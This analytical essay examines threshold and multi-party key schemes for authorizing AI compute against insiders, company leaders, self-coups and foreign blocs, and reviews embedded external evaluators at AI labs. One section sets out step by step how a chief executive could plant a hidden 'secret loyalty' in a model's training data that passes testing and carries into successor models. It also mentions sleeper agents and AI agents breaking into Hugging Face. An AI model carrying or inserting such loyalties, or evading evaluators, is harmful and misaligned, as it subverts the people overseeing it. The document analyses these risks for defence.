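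Five possible threats to the nine-key example each control a different set of keys. A rogue insider controls one officer's key, and the firm's leaders control both officers' keys. An executive with the firm's cooperation controls those two keys and E. Full domestic capture gives one actor every domestic key, perhaps through loyal appointments, intimidation or a self-coup that has already succeeded. In a foreign bloc, both allies and the international body use their keys together. The results below assume that any five keys can authorize.

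| Threat | Keys it controls | Result under 5-of-9 | Further keys it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | F1 | Stopped | 4 |
| Firm's leadership | F1, F2 | Stopped | 3 |
| Executive with the firm | F1, F2, E | Stopped | 2 |
| Full domestic capture | F1, F2, E, L, J, C | Succeeds | None |
| Foreign bloc | A1, A2, I | Stopped | 2 |

The rule stops every threat except full domestic capture, which controls one more key than it needs. Full domestic capture includes every key that the insider, the leadership, or the executive with the firm could control, so a rule that stopped it would also stop those three. Writing the smaller threats separately is still useful, because a designer may decide that stopping full domestic capture has too many drawbacks and settle for stopping only the smaller ones.

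Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer point out in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* that nobody needs to know in advance which threat on the list will occur. But the method protects only against the coalitions on the list. If the firm's leaders made a deal with the foreign bloc, together they would control five keys (F1, F2, A1, A2 and I), just enough to satisfy the 5-of-9 rule, which stops each of them separately. Whether to put that alliance on the list is a political judgment.

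Keyholders may also disagree about which threats belong on the list. A company may fear its government, while an ally may fear both. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) extends the mathematics to participants who make different assumptions about whom to trust. A simpler approach is to put everyone's fears on one list, though each addition makes the list harder to satisfy.

### Every protection is also a veto

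A rule stops a coalition exactly when everyone outside the coalition forms a blocking set, meaning they can keep a workload from running by all refusing to sign. If the rule stops the coalition, its members cannot approve a workload even if they all sign, so the workload does not run when everyone else refuses. Conversely, if the outsiders can block a workload by refusing together, the coalition cannot authorize one without at least one of them.

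For full domestic capture, the outsiders are A1, A2 and I. They cannot block it under the 5-of-9 rule, because the other six keys are enough. Any rule that stops full domestic capture must let these three halt the chips by refusing together, and they could use that power to block an ordinary request as well as a coup. The chips would halt whether the allies refused in order to stop a usurper or because they wanted a competitor's training run to fail, which gives the allies bargaining power.

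A designer who only counts keys has to raise the threshold to seven to stop full domestic capture. That gives a veto to all 84 possible groups of three keyholders, though only one of them needed it. One of the others is F1, F2 and E, so the company's leaders and the executive could together cut off everyone else's computing power.

### When a rule can be both safe and usable

Legitimate work has to continue when some keyholders refuse, disappear or lose their keys. A designer therefore needs a signing list of the coalitions that might sign wrongly and a refusal list of the groups that might refuse together. A rule is safe if no coalition on the signing list can authorize anything. It is usable if the remaining keyholders can still authorize work when any one group on the refusal list refuses.

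A rule that is both safe and usable exists exactly when no coalition on the signing list and group on the refusal list together include every keyholder. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose a coalition S on the signing list and a group R on the refusal list together include every keyholder. When R refuses, all the remaining keyholders are in S. A usable rule lets those keyholders authorize work, so S can authorize it too, and the rule is not safe.

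The condition is also sufficient. Suppose any group can authorize work unless all its members belong to a single coalition on the signing list. This rule is safe because no coalition on that list can authorize work alone. When R refuses, the remaining keyholders cannot all belong to one signing coalition S, because S and R would then include everyone, which the condition rules out. The remaining keyholders can therefore authorize work, so the rule is also usable.

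That is the most permissive safe rule. The strictest usable rule requires signatures from everyone left after one of the listed refusals. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) uses the same construction for networks of computers, under the name "canonical quorum system." Any rule between these extremes also works, so designers have some freedom to decide who gets which veto.

Hirt and Maurer found nearly the same condition for a different task, in which several people compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Some participants may follow the procedure but secretly pool what they learn. Every computation can be made secure against them if and only if no two sets in the adversary structure together include all the participants. Cryptographers call this condition Q2.

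When the signing list and the refusal list are the same, the condition for compute keys is Q2. *Quorum-Based Secure Multi-party Computation* (Beaver and Wool) gives a short proof that Q2 holds exactly when, for any two bad coalitions, the group outside one shares a member with the group outside the other. The nine-key example fails this test because full domestic capture and the foreign bloc together hold all nine keys, so nobody is outside both.

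The signing list and the refusal list can differ. Fitzi and colleagues distinguish an adversary who only reads a participant's data from one who takes full control of the participant, and a similar distinction applies to keys. If a thief copies a key, both the thief and the rightful holder can sign with it, so the key belongs only on the signing list. If soldiers arrest a keyholder but cannot get the key, it belongs only on the refusal list. If the keyholder obeys the soldiers, the key belongs on both.

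Sometimes a designer must also consider conflicting approvals. Any two groups of five out of nine keyholders share at least one member, so two rival governments cannot both collect five signatures unless somebody signs for both, as a corrupt keyholder might. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar case, in which all the approving states agree on stricter rules for chips but a few secretly sign an extension of the old ones.

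To rule this out, any two authorizing groups must share an honest member. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) combines that requirement with a version of usability, which requires that some authorizing group always remain outside the failing set. Both requirements can be met only under a stronger condition, Q3, that no three sets on the list together include everyone.

#### Domestic capture or foreign refusal

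By the existence condition, no rule for the nine keys can both resist full domestic capture and keep the chips running when keyholders A1, A2 and I all refuse to sign. Only the six domestic signatures are then left, and chips that accept those six from loyal keyholders will also accept them from captured ones. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the signatures are identical in both cases. If a proposal is said to do both, either that claim is mistaken or somebody has an override that is not on the list of keys.

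A designer can weaken one of the two demands. Suppose a rule requires some foreign signatures as well as domestic ones. If a domestic usurper might corrupt b of the foreign keyholders, and r others might refuse to sign for legitimate work, the scheme needs at least b + r + 1 foreign keys. With three foreign keys, requiring two foreign signatures allows for one corrupt keyholder and one refusal. If two keyholders might refuse, the designer can require only one foreign signature, and so must assume that no foreign keyholder is corrupt.

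Adding a tenth keyholder who belongs to neither group also meets the condition. But when A1, A2 and I refuse, the six domestic keyholders must be able to authorize work with the newcomer's signature but not without it, so the newcomer alone decides whether the chips run.

Another way to reduce this drawback is to require different numbers of signatures for different permissions. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, all approvers must sign new rules for chips, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the current ones, so one state can't threaten to stop the whole system by refusing to sign. In the nine-key example, however, a majority rule for extensions would let someone with all six domestic keys keep running everything the current rules allow, which may be enough for a self-coup.

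They also suggest applying vetoes to chips used for AI research, while other chips revert to a fallback ruleset that still permits most everyday uses. A fallback ruleset is the limited set of computations that chips allow after a licence lapses. The more it permits, the less a refusal disrupts ordinary users, but a usurper can also run whatever it permits. Aarne and Petrie warn that a fallback ruleset would be technically very hard to include in early versions of the hardware.

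### Building a compound rule

A rule that requires any four of the six domestic keys and any two of the three foreign keys stops all five threats. Full domestic capture lacks foreign signatures, the foreign bloc lacks domestic ones, and the executive with the firm has only three domestic keys. The drawback is that any three domestic keyholders, or any two foreign ones, can block approval. Beaver and Wool describe a related tradeoff in joint computation, where rules based on particular groups can withstand some dishonest majorities but not certain dishonest minorities.

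Giving some keyholders more weight than others is a simple way to express rank, but it cannot express every rule. Shamir suggested weights for signing company checks. The president gets three shares, each vice-president gets two, and each other executive gets one. A signature requires three shares, so the president can sign alone.

Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, prove this with four people in two pairs. Suppose a French company may authorize work with the French regulator, and a German company may do so with the German regulator, but no mixed pair may. Under any weights, each of the two permitted pairs must reach the threshold, so the heavier member of each has at least half the required weight. Together, the two heavier members therefore also reach the threshold, even though they are a mixed pair.

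No set of weights works for the four-and-two rule either. The rule accepts four domestic keys with two foreign ones but rejects six domestic keys with one foreign one, so a foreign key must weigh more than two domestic keys. It also rejects three domestic keys with three foreign ones, so a domestic key must weigh more than a foreign key. These requirements contradict each other, and varying the weights within each group does not help, because the same contradiction applies to the group averages.

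Benaloh and Leichter's solution is to split the secret before sharing it. Take the key 7 again, with arithmetic that wraps at 11:

1. Split 7 into two random parts that add up to it, say 4 for the domestic group and 3 for the foreign group.
2. Share the 4 using a random curve that any four points determine, such as 4 + 4x + x² + x³.
3. Share the 3 using a random line, which any two points determine, such as 3 + 5x.

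| Group | Part to recover | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, any four of six | 4 | F1: 10; F2: 2; E: 8; L: 1; J: 9; C: 5 |
| Foreign, any two of three | 3 | A1: 8; A2: 2; I: 7 |

A1 and A2 hold 8 and 2. The step from 8 to 2 is −6, which wraps to 5, so their line starts at 8 − 5 = 3. Four domestic keyholders recover the 4 by a similar but longer calculation, and adding the two parts gives the key, 7. An actor who controls all six domestic shares also recovers the 4, but learns nothing about the foreign part. Since the foreign part could be any number from 0 to 10, the key could also be any number in that range.

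The same steps can build any access structure. The dealer splits the secret into random parts for an "and," gives each side a complete copy for an "or," and uses Shamir's curve for "any k of these." The dealer can also split a part again, so a rule can have groups within groups.

Some rules require an impractical number of shares when there are many participants, but not when there are only nine keyholders. Benaloh and Leichter report that even the earlier method of Ito and colleagues gives each of n participants at most on the order of 2ⁿ shares. For nine people, that is roughly 500 shares each, which is a trivial amount of data.

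Only threshold signing requires splitting. With multisignature, the chip can check for four valid signatures from one list and two from another.

### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, executives insert magnetic cards into a machine that assembles the company's signature key, signs the check and then destroys its copy. It briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has tampered with the machine can save a copy and sign alone from then on.

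Joint signing avoids that moment. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the signer raises a number representing the message to the power of a secret key. Suppose the message is 2 and the key is 7, so the signature is 2⁷ = 128. The domestic group uses its part of the key, 4, to compute 2⁴ = 16, and the foreign group uses its part, 3, to compute 2³ = 8. Anyone can then multiply 16 by 8 to get 128, without either group showing the other its part. With numbers this small, an observer could work out from 16 that the domestic group's part is 4. Real systems use arithmetic on numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

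Members of each group can combine partial results in a similar way, so that no machine needs to assemble even the 4 or the 3. A machine that has been tampered with might still mislead the keyholders about the request they are approving. Its owner would then get one false licence, and would have to ask the keyholders again to get another.

The dealer who split the key could also have kept a copy. The keyholders can avoid using a dealer if each group chooses its own part at random. The key is then the sum of the parts, and nobody needs to know the whole key.

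### What the sets leave out

When a rule "stops" a coalition, the people outside the coalition can refuse its request. Whether they would depends on their courage, their interests and what they know about the request. An honest judge who believes a false description of a workload will sign the request, just as a captured judge would.

The sets also describe only a single moment. A head of government who already has the firm's cooperation might replace the court this year and the legislature's appointee next year. That raises the total from three keys to five, enough under the 5-of-9 rule, without any change to the citizen panel. Keyholders would miss this if they checked the sets only when adopting the scheme, so they would do better to recalculate how many more keys each threat needs after each appointment.

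Shamir's answer to gradual theft was for the holders to periodically replace the curve with a new random one that has the same height at zero. In the two-of-three example, they might replace 7 + 3x with 7 + 6x, which gives new shares of 2, 8 and 3. A thief who combines the first person's old share, 10, with the second person's new share, 8, gets 1 instead of 7. This works only if enough people delete their old shares, and it doesn't protect against gradual pressure, because a captured keyholder also receives a new share.

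Bribery is difficult to represent because a keyholder is either in a set or outside it. A real official might refuse money but accept a pardon, and a briber will look for the cheapest combination of keyholders. Under the 5-of-9 rule, an executive with the firm's help can bribe any two of the six remaining keyholders. Under the four-and-two rule, they must bribe three, one domestic and two foreign, and have fewer substitutes to choose from. Listing each keyholder's price would make the comparison more realistic, but those prices are unknown.

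The model handles physical force worst. A military faction that holds no key corresponds to the empty set, so in the model every rule stops it, even one that lets a single company officer authorize everything. But soldiers can add keys to the faction's set by threatening keyholders. They can also arrest or kill keyholders, whose missing approvals can then block everyone else. Or they can ignore the keys and attack the chips directly, and a list of keyholders doesn't show how long the chips would withstand an attack.

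## Rogue employees and company leaders: what keys inside the firm can stop

Some of the people best placed to steal a frontier model's weights work for the company that trained it. The company can stop most of them from acting alone by requiring a colleague's approval, without giving a key to any outsider. This does very little to stop the company's leaders, because they choose which colleagues give approval.

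### A second signature against a lone insider

Two-person approval starts when an engineer asks to copy weights or begin a large run. The system shows the request to a second authorized person, who approves it from their own account, ideally with a physical security token that the engineer doesn't have. The system then grants access for a limited time and records both names. In the nine-key example, if approval requires both of the firm's keys, F1 and F2, a rogue holder of F1 can't authorize anything alone.

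Companies can also shrink the group of people who might go rogue. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) advises companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, limit how many people can access them, and run programs for spotting insider threats. It also lists 38 ways to attack the weights and sets out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers.

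The leading laboratories say they have adopted some of these measures. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people must approve any grant of access to the storage that holds its sensitive research weights. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it required two-party authorization for access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because weight files are very large, such limits give security staff time to notice a theft. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect models of a given capability. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's May 2025 standard also left sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the company wasn't claiming that two-party authorization would stop all of its own staff.

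How well two-person approval works depends heavily on who picks the second person. Suppose 20 people can approve requests, and one of them is a thief with an accomplice among the other 19. If the thief can choose the approver, the control fails every time. If the system chooses at random from the other 19, each request has about a 5 percent chance of going to the accomplice, and the thief will probably have to explain a request to an honest colleague before that happens.

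Fraud figures also fit the idea that collusion defeats approval rules. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyzed 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more acted together, according to *Reporte a las Naciones 2026*, an edition of the same study. However, the losses may be larger in group cases simply because large schemes need more people.

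The second signer also reviews only what the system shows them. An engineer needs no further approval to change the training data of an approved run, unless the rule covers changes to data and code. The administrators who maintain the approval system may be able to bypass it entirely.

### When the adversary appoints both approvers

Suppose the chief executive wants a run that the holder of F2 thinks is improper. If the holder refuses to sign, the executive can give the key to someone more cooperative. If nobody suitable will take it, the executive can rewrite the procedure so that some work, such as urgent security work, needs only one signature. Often neither step is necessary, because the executive also controls how staff describe the run to the keyholder. The executive's office also controls the keyholder's pay and promotion, which gives the keyholder reasons not to examine the run too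 closely.

Each of these steps could be within the executive's ordinary powers. This is why F1 and F2 are both counted among the keys the firm's leaders control, and why extra company keys add so little protection against those leaders. A rule that ten officers must all sign would be hard for one rogue engineer to get past, but the chief executive can replace all ten officers.

When a manager bypasses a control that binds their subordinates, accountants call it management override. In the 2026 ACFE study, frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. More than half of the frauds happened because the organization lacked a control or someone overrode one. In ACFE's *2024 report to the nations* (2024), missing controls were behind 32 percent of cases and override was behind 19 percent. Not every override is by an executive, though.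 Executives also have access to more money, so rank alone would explain some of the gap in losses.

ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* reports that only 10 percent of the 2026 cases came from executive or upper management. Leaders thus account for few of the cases but the largest losses. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports that management review was associated with the largest reduction in losses of any control in the study, 55 percent, but a chief executive has no manager to carry out that review.

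Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) studied 347 cases of alleged fraudulent reporting by US public companies between 1998 and 2007. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of accounting bodies, commissioned the study. The Securities and Exchange Commission had named the chief executive in 72 percent of the cases, and the chief executive or the chief financial officer in 89 percent. These are only the cases that the regulator found and pursued, and it may prefer to name senior people. The figures also don't measure how many chief executives are dishonest. But they suggest that when a company deceives outsiders on a large scale, the chief executive, who would be choosing the company's keyholders, is often involved.

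### A board with the authority and without the staff

A board of directors is a natural candidate to hold a key against a chief executive because it can dismiss one, but it may not be able to enforce the dismissal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. It clearly had the authority to do so, but it couldn't keep him from returning. This example doesn't assume that Altman was seeking a power grab.

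On 17 November four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, who resigned from the company the same day. The four gave staff and investors little further explanation. On 20 November Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

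OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November, and three of the four directors lost their seats. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that a law firm's review of the affair had found that the directors acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, the directors had explained themselves badly, and a pending deal would have let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Whatever combination of these motivated employees, the directors couldn't run OpenAI without them.

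A compute key would probably not have saved OpenAI's directors. They could have stopped the company's locked chips by refusing to sign, but that would have punished the whole company to hold out against one person. Meanwhile, Microsoft could have put the same engineers to work on chips outside the directors' control. A board's key would matter in a fight like that only if it covered the chips of whichever company the staff might join.

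The case is more encouraging about staff, who acted together to reverse a decision by the company's highest formal authority in under five days. They could presumably also force a chief executive to reverse orders they thought were dangerous, as long as the company still needed its staff.

### When the company no longer needs the people who might refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe how that need could disappear without anyone planning a coup. A company builds an AI system to do the work of senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would reduce productivity too much. The resulting system will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, including one to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to someone. A human engineer given that instruction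 might have refused, resigned or called a journalist.

Automation could similarly undermine two-person approval. As requests multiply, a company will be tempted to let an AI system check them and provide the second signature. If the company's leaders set that system's instructions, they can supply both signatures without having to persuade or replace a colleague.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how far this has gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions in November 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but the public still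 can't see much of the evidence that bears on whether Anthropic's employees could stop a project by refusing to work on it.

### A secret loyalty in a run that everyone approved

Even keyholders who are brave, independent and attentive can sign for the wrong thing. The steps below follow the account of secret loyalties by Davidson and colleagues, with compute keys added:

1. The chief executive tells the company's research AI to prepare a normal successor model, and to add some training examples that reward it for serving the executive in particular circumstances.
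2. The company asks for authorization. Its request gives the model's name, the amount of computation, the dates and the policy, all accurately.
3. The keyholders find nothing wrong and sign. The chips perform exactly the computation in the request.
4. Testers examine the finished model. It behaves well, because their tests don't reproduce the circumstances that would trigger the loyalty.
5. The company uses the model to help train its successor, and the model passes the loyalty on.

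A scheme with nine honest keyholders would fail here as completely as one with two, because nobody has lied about any of the information the request must include. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already built "sleeper agents," models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These are only proofs of concept, and passing a loyalty through several generations of models would be harder than planting it in one.

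The fourth step is the easiest to believe. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings where the tests took place. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking only the finished model comes too late for some of the worst problems, such as a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while still inside the company.

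Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing the training data and the code as well as the model. They also want research AI systems that refuse to insert secret loyalties, and security that holds up against senior executives. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. For example, whoever controls an AI system's next round of training can train it to stop refusing.

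### Trusts, whistleblowers and petitions

A company could give its second key to a body that the chief executive doesn't appoint. One candidate is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. A trustee would be a better keyholder than an officer on the payroll. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so an executive with those stockholders' support could get around the trustees. The rules for changing who holds the trust's key would need to be harder to alter than the trust itself.

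Directors and trustees also get most of their information from the people they supervise. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The COSO study found relatively few differences between the boards of fraudulent companies and those of similar honest ones, which suggests that a board's formal qualities offer little protection.

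An employee may know something the directors don't, and the law can make it safer to speak up. Since January 2026, California has protected certain AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks. This protection helps only if an employee notices a problem and reports it in time, and the company still decides who keeps their access in the meantime.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how quickly employees can lose that access. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that July. He says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety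 researchers* (2026). A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and denies punishing them for speaking out about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts which version is right, but someone choosing keyholders doesn't need to know. Companies must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a leader can use the same power to remove a keyholder who refuses to sign. If an employee in Korbak's position had held F2, OpenAI could have given the key to someone else the same day.

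Employees can try to protect one another by acting together. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. They also say that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak. Both can be true, because it is easier to sign a petition with hundreds of others than to be the only one objecting in a meeting. Employees also can't organize against a few training examples that none of them has seen.

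### What has come of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious promise, committing the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

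Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

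METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, though, so the September pledge can't fully explain its willingness to disagree.

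OpenAI's version, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research group Transluce has six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, are the other two assessors. Their terms differ a good deal:

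| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Pre-approved staff contacts; limits on using what employees say |
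| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The limits on assessors' conversations with employees matter most for catching a leader. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would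 have to expect the company to find out.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this term and a safeguard that Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. He welcomes the program because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

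Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Time is short too. When METR and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. They were investigating an incident that everybody knew had happened, and finding a loyalty that the company's own leader had hidden would be harder.

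Apollo's work comes closest to addressing this problem. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. But if the chief executive ordered the secret loyalty, a model that serves the executive is doing what the head of the developer intended, so Apollo could pass it. Apollo might still notice something odd in the training data, if the selection OpenAI shares includes the relevant data.

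Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. But it will pay the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, directly for an evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, so the payment alone doesn't make it dependent, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect.

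SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's published disagreement shows that an evaluator can be useful even so. But the objection is right about keys, because none of these evaluators holds one. If METR found an obvious secret loyalty, it could tell the company and, within the agreed terms, the public, but it couldn't stop the run. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, by contrast, have a regulator behind them that can give the bank orders.

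### What one outside key adds

Requiring a signature from someone outside the firm means that its leaders can no longer authorize a run by themselves. They have to deceive or win over somebody whom they can't dismiss. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the leaders control both company keys. Each outside keyholder would wrongly sign an improper request 20 percent of the time, and would fail to sign a legitimate one 10 percent of the time, through absence, error or stubbornness. If the outside keyholders act independently, the results are:

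| Outside signatures required | Improper request succeeds | Legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One, from a single keyholder | 20% | 10% |
| One, from either of two keyholders | 36% | 1% |
| Two, from both of two keyholders | 4% | 19% |
| Two, from any of three keyholders | about 10% | about 3% |

The first outside key makes the biggest difference, cutting the leaders' success rate from 100 percent to 20. It also lets one person halt the company, which creates a risk of hold-up. Requiring two signatures out of three reduces both the leaders' chances and the hold-up risk compared with a single outside key, but that advantage depends on the keyholders' independence. If all three rely on the company's own description of the run, a description that fools one will probably fool the others, and the leaders' success rate rises back toward 20 percent. In that case, an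 evaluator who reports to the keyholders, and whose access the company can't withdraw, may be worth more than a fourth key.

An outside signature works only if it is also needed to change the rules or replace keyholders, and if the company doesn't run the signing service. Even then, the outside keyholder would probably approve the run with the hidden loyalty. If someone later discovered the loyalty, the keyholder could refuse to renew the licence, whereas a company officer who refused might lose their job.

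If the firm's leaders are the only threat, a government regulator is a reasonable choice to hold the outside key. The company can't dismiss the regulator's officials, and they can require it to produce documents under penalty of law. But in many countries regulators answer to the head of government, who may be the next person to attempt a power grab.

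## Keyholders who could outlast a head of government's self-coup

A head of government commands the police, appoints many officials and can usually find a lawyer to call an order legal. Keyholders are useful against a self-coup only if they can keep refusing after the dismissals and arrests start. Many offices that look independent would fail this test because the leader could replace the officeholder the next day.

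### What the datasets count

In Asia Times, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright describe a self-coup as illegal action by a sitting leader against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. They counted 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders from 1945 through South Korea's in December 2024. More than four in five (at least 37) succeeded, compared with only half of ordinary coup attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers coups of all kinds, records 472 successes and 408 failures from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate that is also about half.

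Leaders choose when to try and presumably hold back when they expect to fail, so these rates overstate how easily a leader could succeed at a typical time. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Its count is probably this high because it includes leaders who were not democratically elected. It also finds that researchers disagree about where and when self-coups have happened. Zhu (2024) studies a narrower group, which he calls autocoups, in which leaders manipulate institutions to extend their time in office.

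Chin and Wright leave out power grabs that follow legal procedure, so they don't count the Bolivian president Evo Morales, who got past his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval. That makes sense for a dataset, but a leader who fills a court with friends and then asks its permission has gained the court's key without attempting a self-coup.

Over half of the self-coup attempts in democracies targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration like South Korea's. Keyholders instructed to stop signing when a leader declares an emergency would have kept signing through the other three quarters.

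### Peru, Tunisia and South Korea

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Troops closed the Congress building and the main courthouse that night and detained opposition politicians. Within days Fujimori had dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges and the members of the constitutional court by decree. Members of Congress met in private and swore in one of his vice presidents as president, but the army ignored them, and polls showed strong public support for Fujimori. Pressure from foreign governments did lead him to hold elections for a new congress that November, but he never restored the old one, and he stayed in power until 2000.

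Kais Saied, Tunisia's president, worked more slowly. On 25 July 2021 he suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and soldiers blocked the parliament's gates. Under the constitution, a Constitutional Court could have reviewed his emergency powers after 30 days, but Tunisia had no such court because its politicians had failed for years to agree on the judges. In February 2022 Saied replaced the council that oversaw the judiciary. When members of parliament met online in March and voted to end his emergency measures, he dissolved parliament the same day. That spring he took control of appointments to the election commission, and in June he dismissed 57 judges. An administrative court suspended most of the dismissals, but the government didn't let the judges return to work.

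South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* quotes the decree, which banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Soldiers flew to the Assembly by helicopter, while citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances. Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission within minutes of Yoon's speech and photographed its servers.

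Shortly after 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, a majority of all 300 seats, so the vote would have failed if soldiers had kept another 40 members out. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) explains that even then, the Assembly could demand that Yoon cancel martial law but couldn't veto it. Yoon complied at about 4:30 a.m.

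OPB attributes his failure partly to soldiers' reluctance to use force, which a political scientist it interviewed traces to memories of the military's actions in May 1980. Chin and Wright similarly find that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites defect. The Assembly's vote mattered so much because soldiers and officials treated it as binding.

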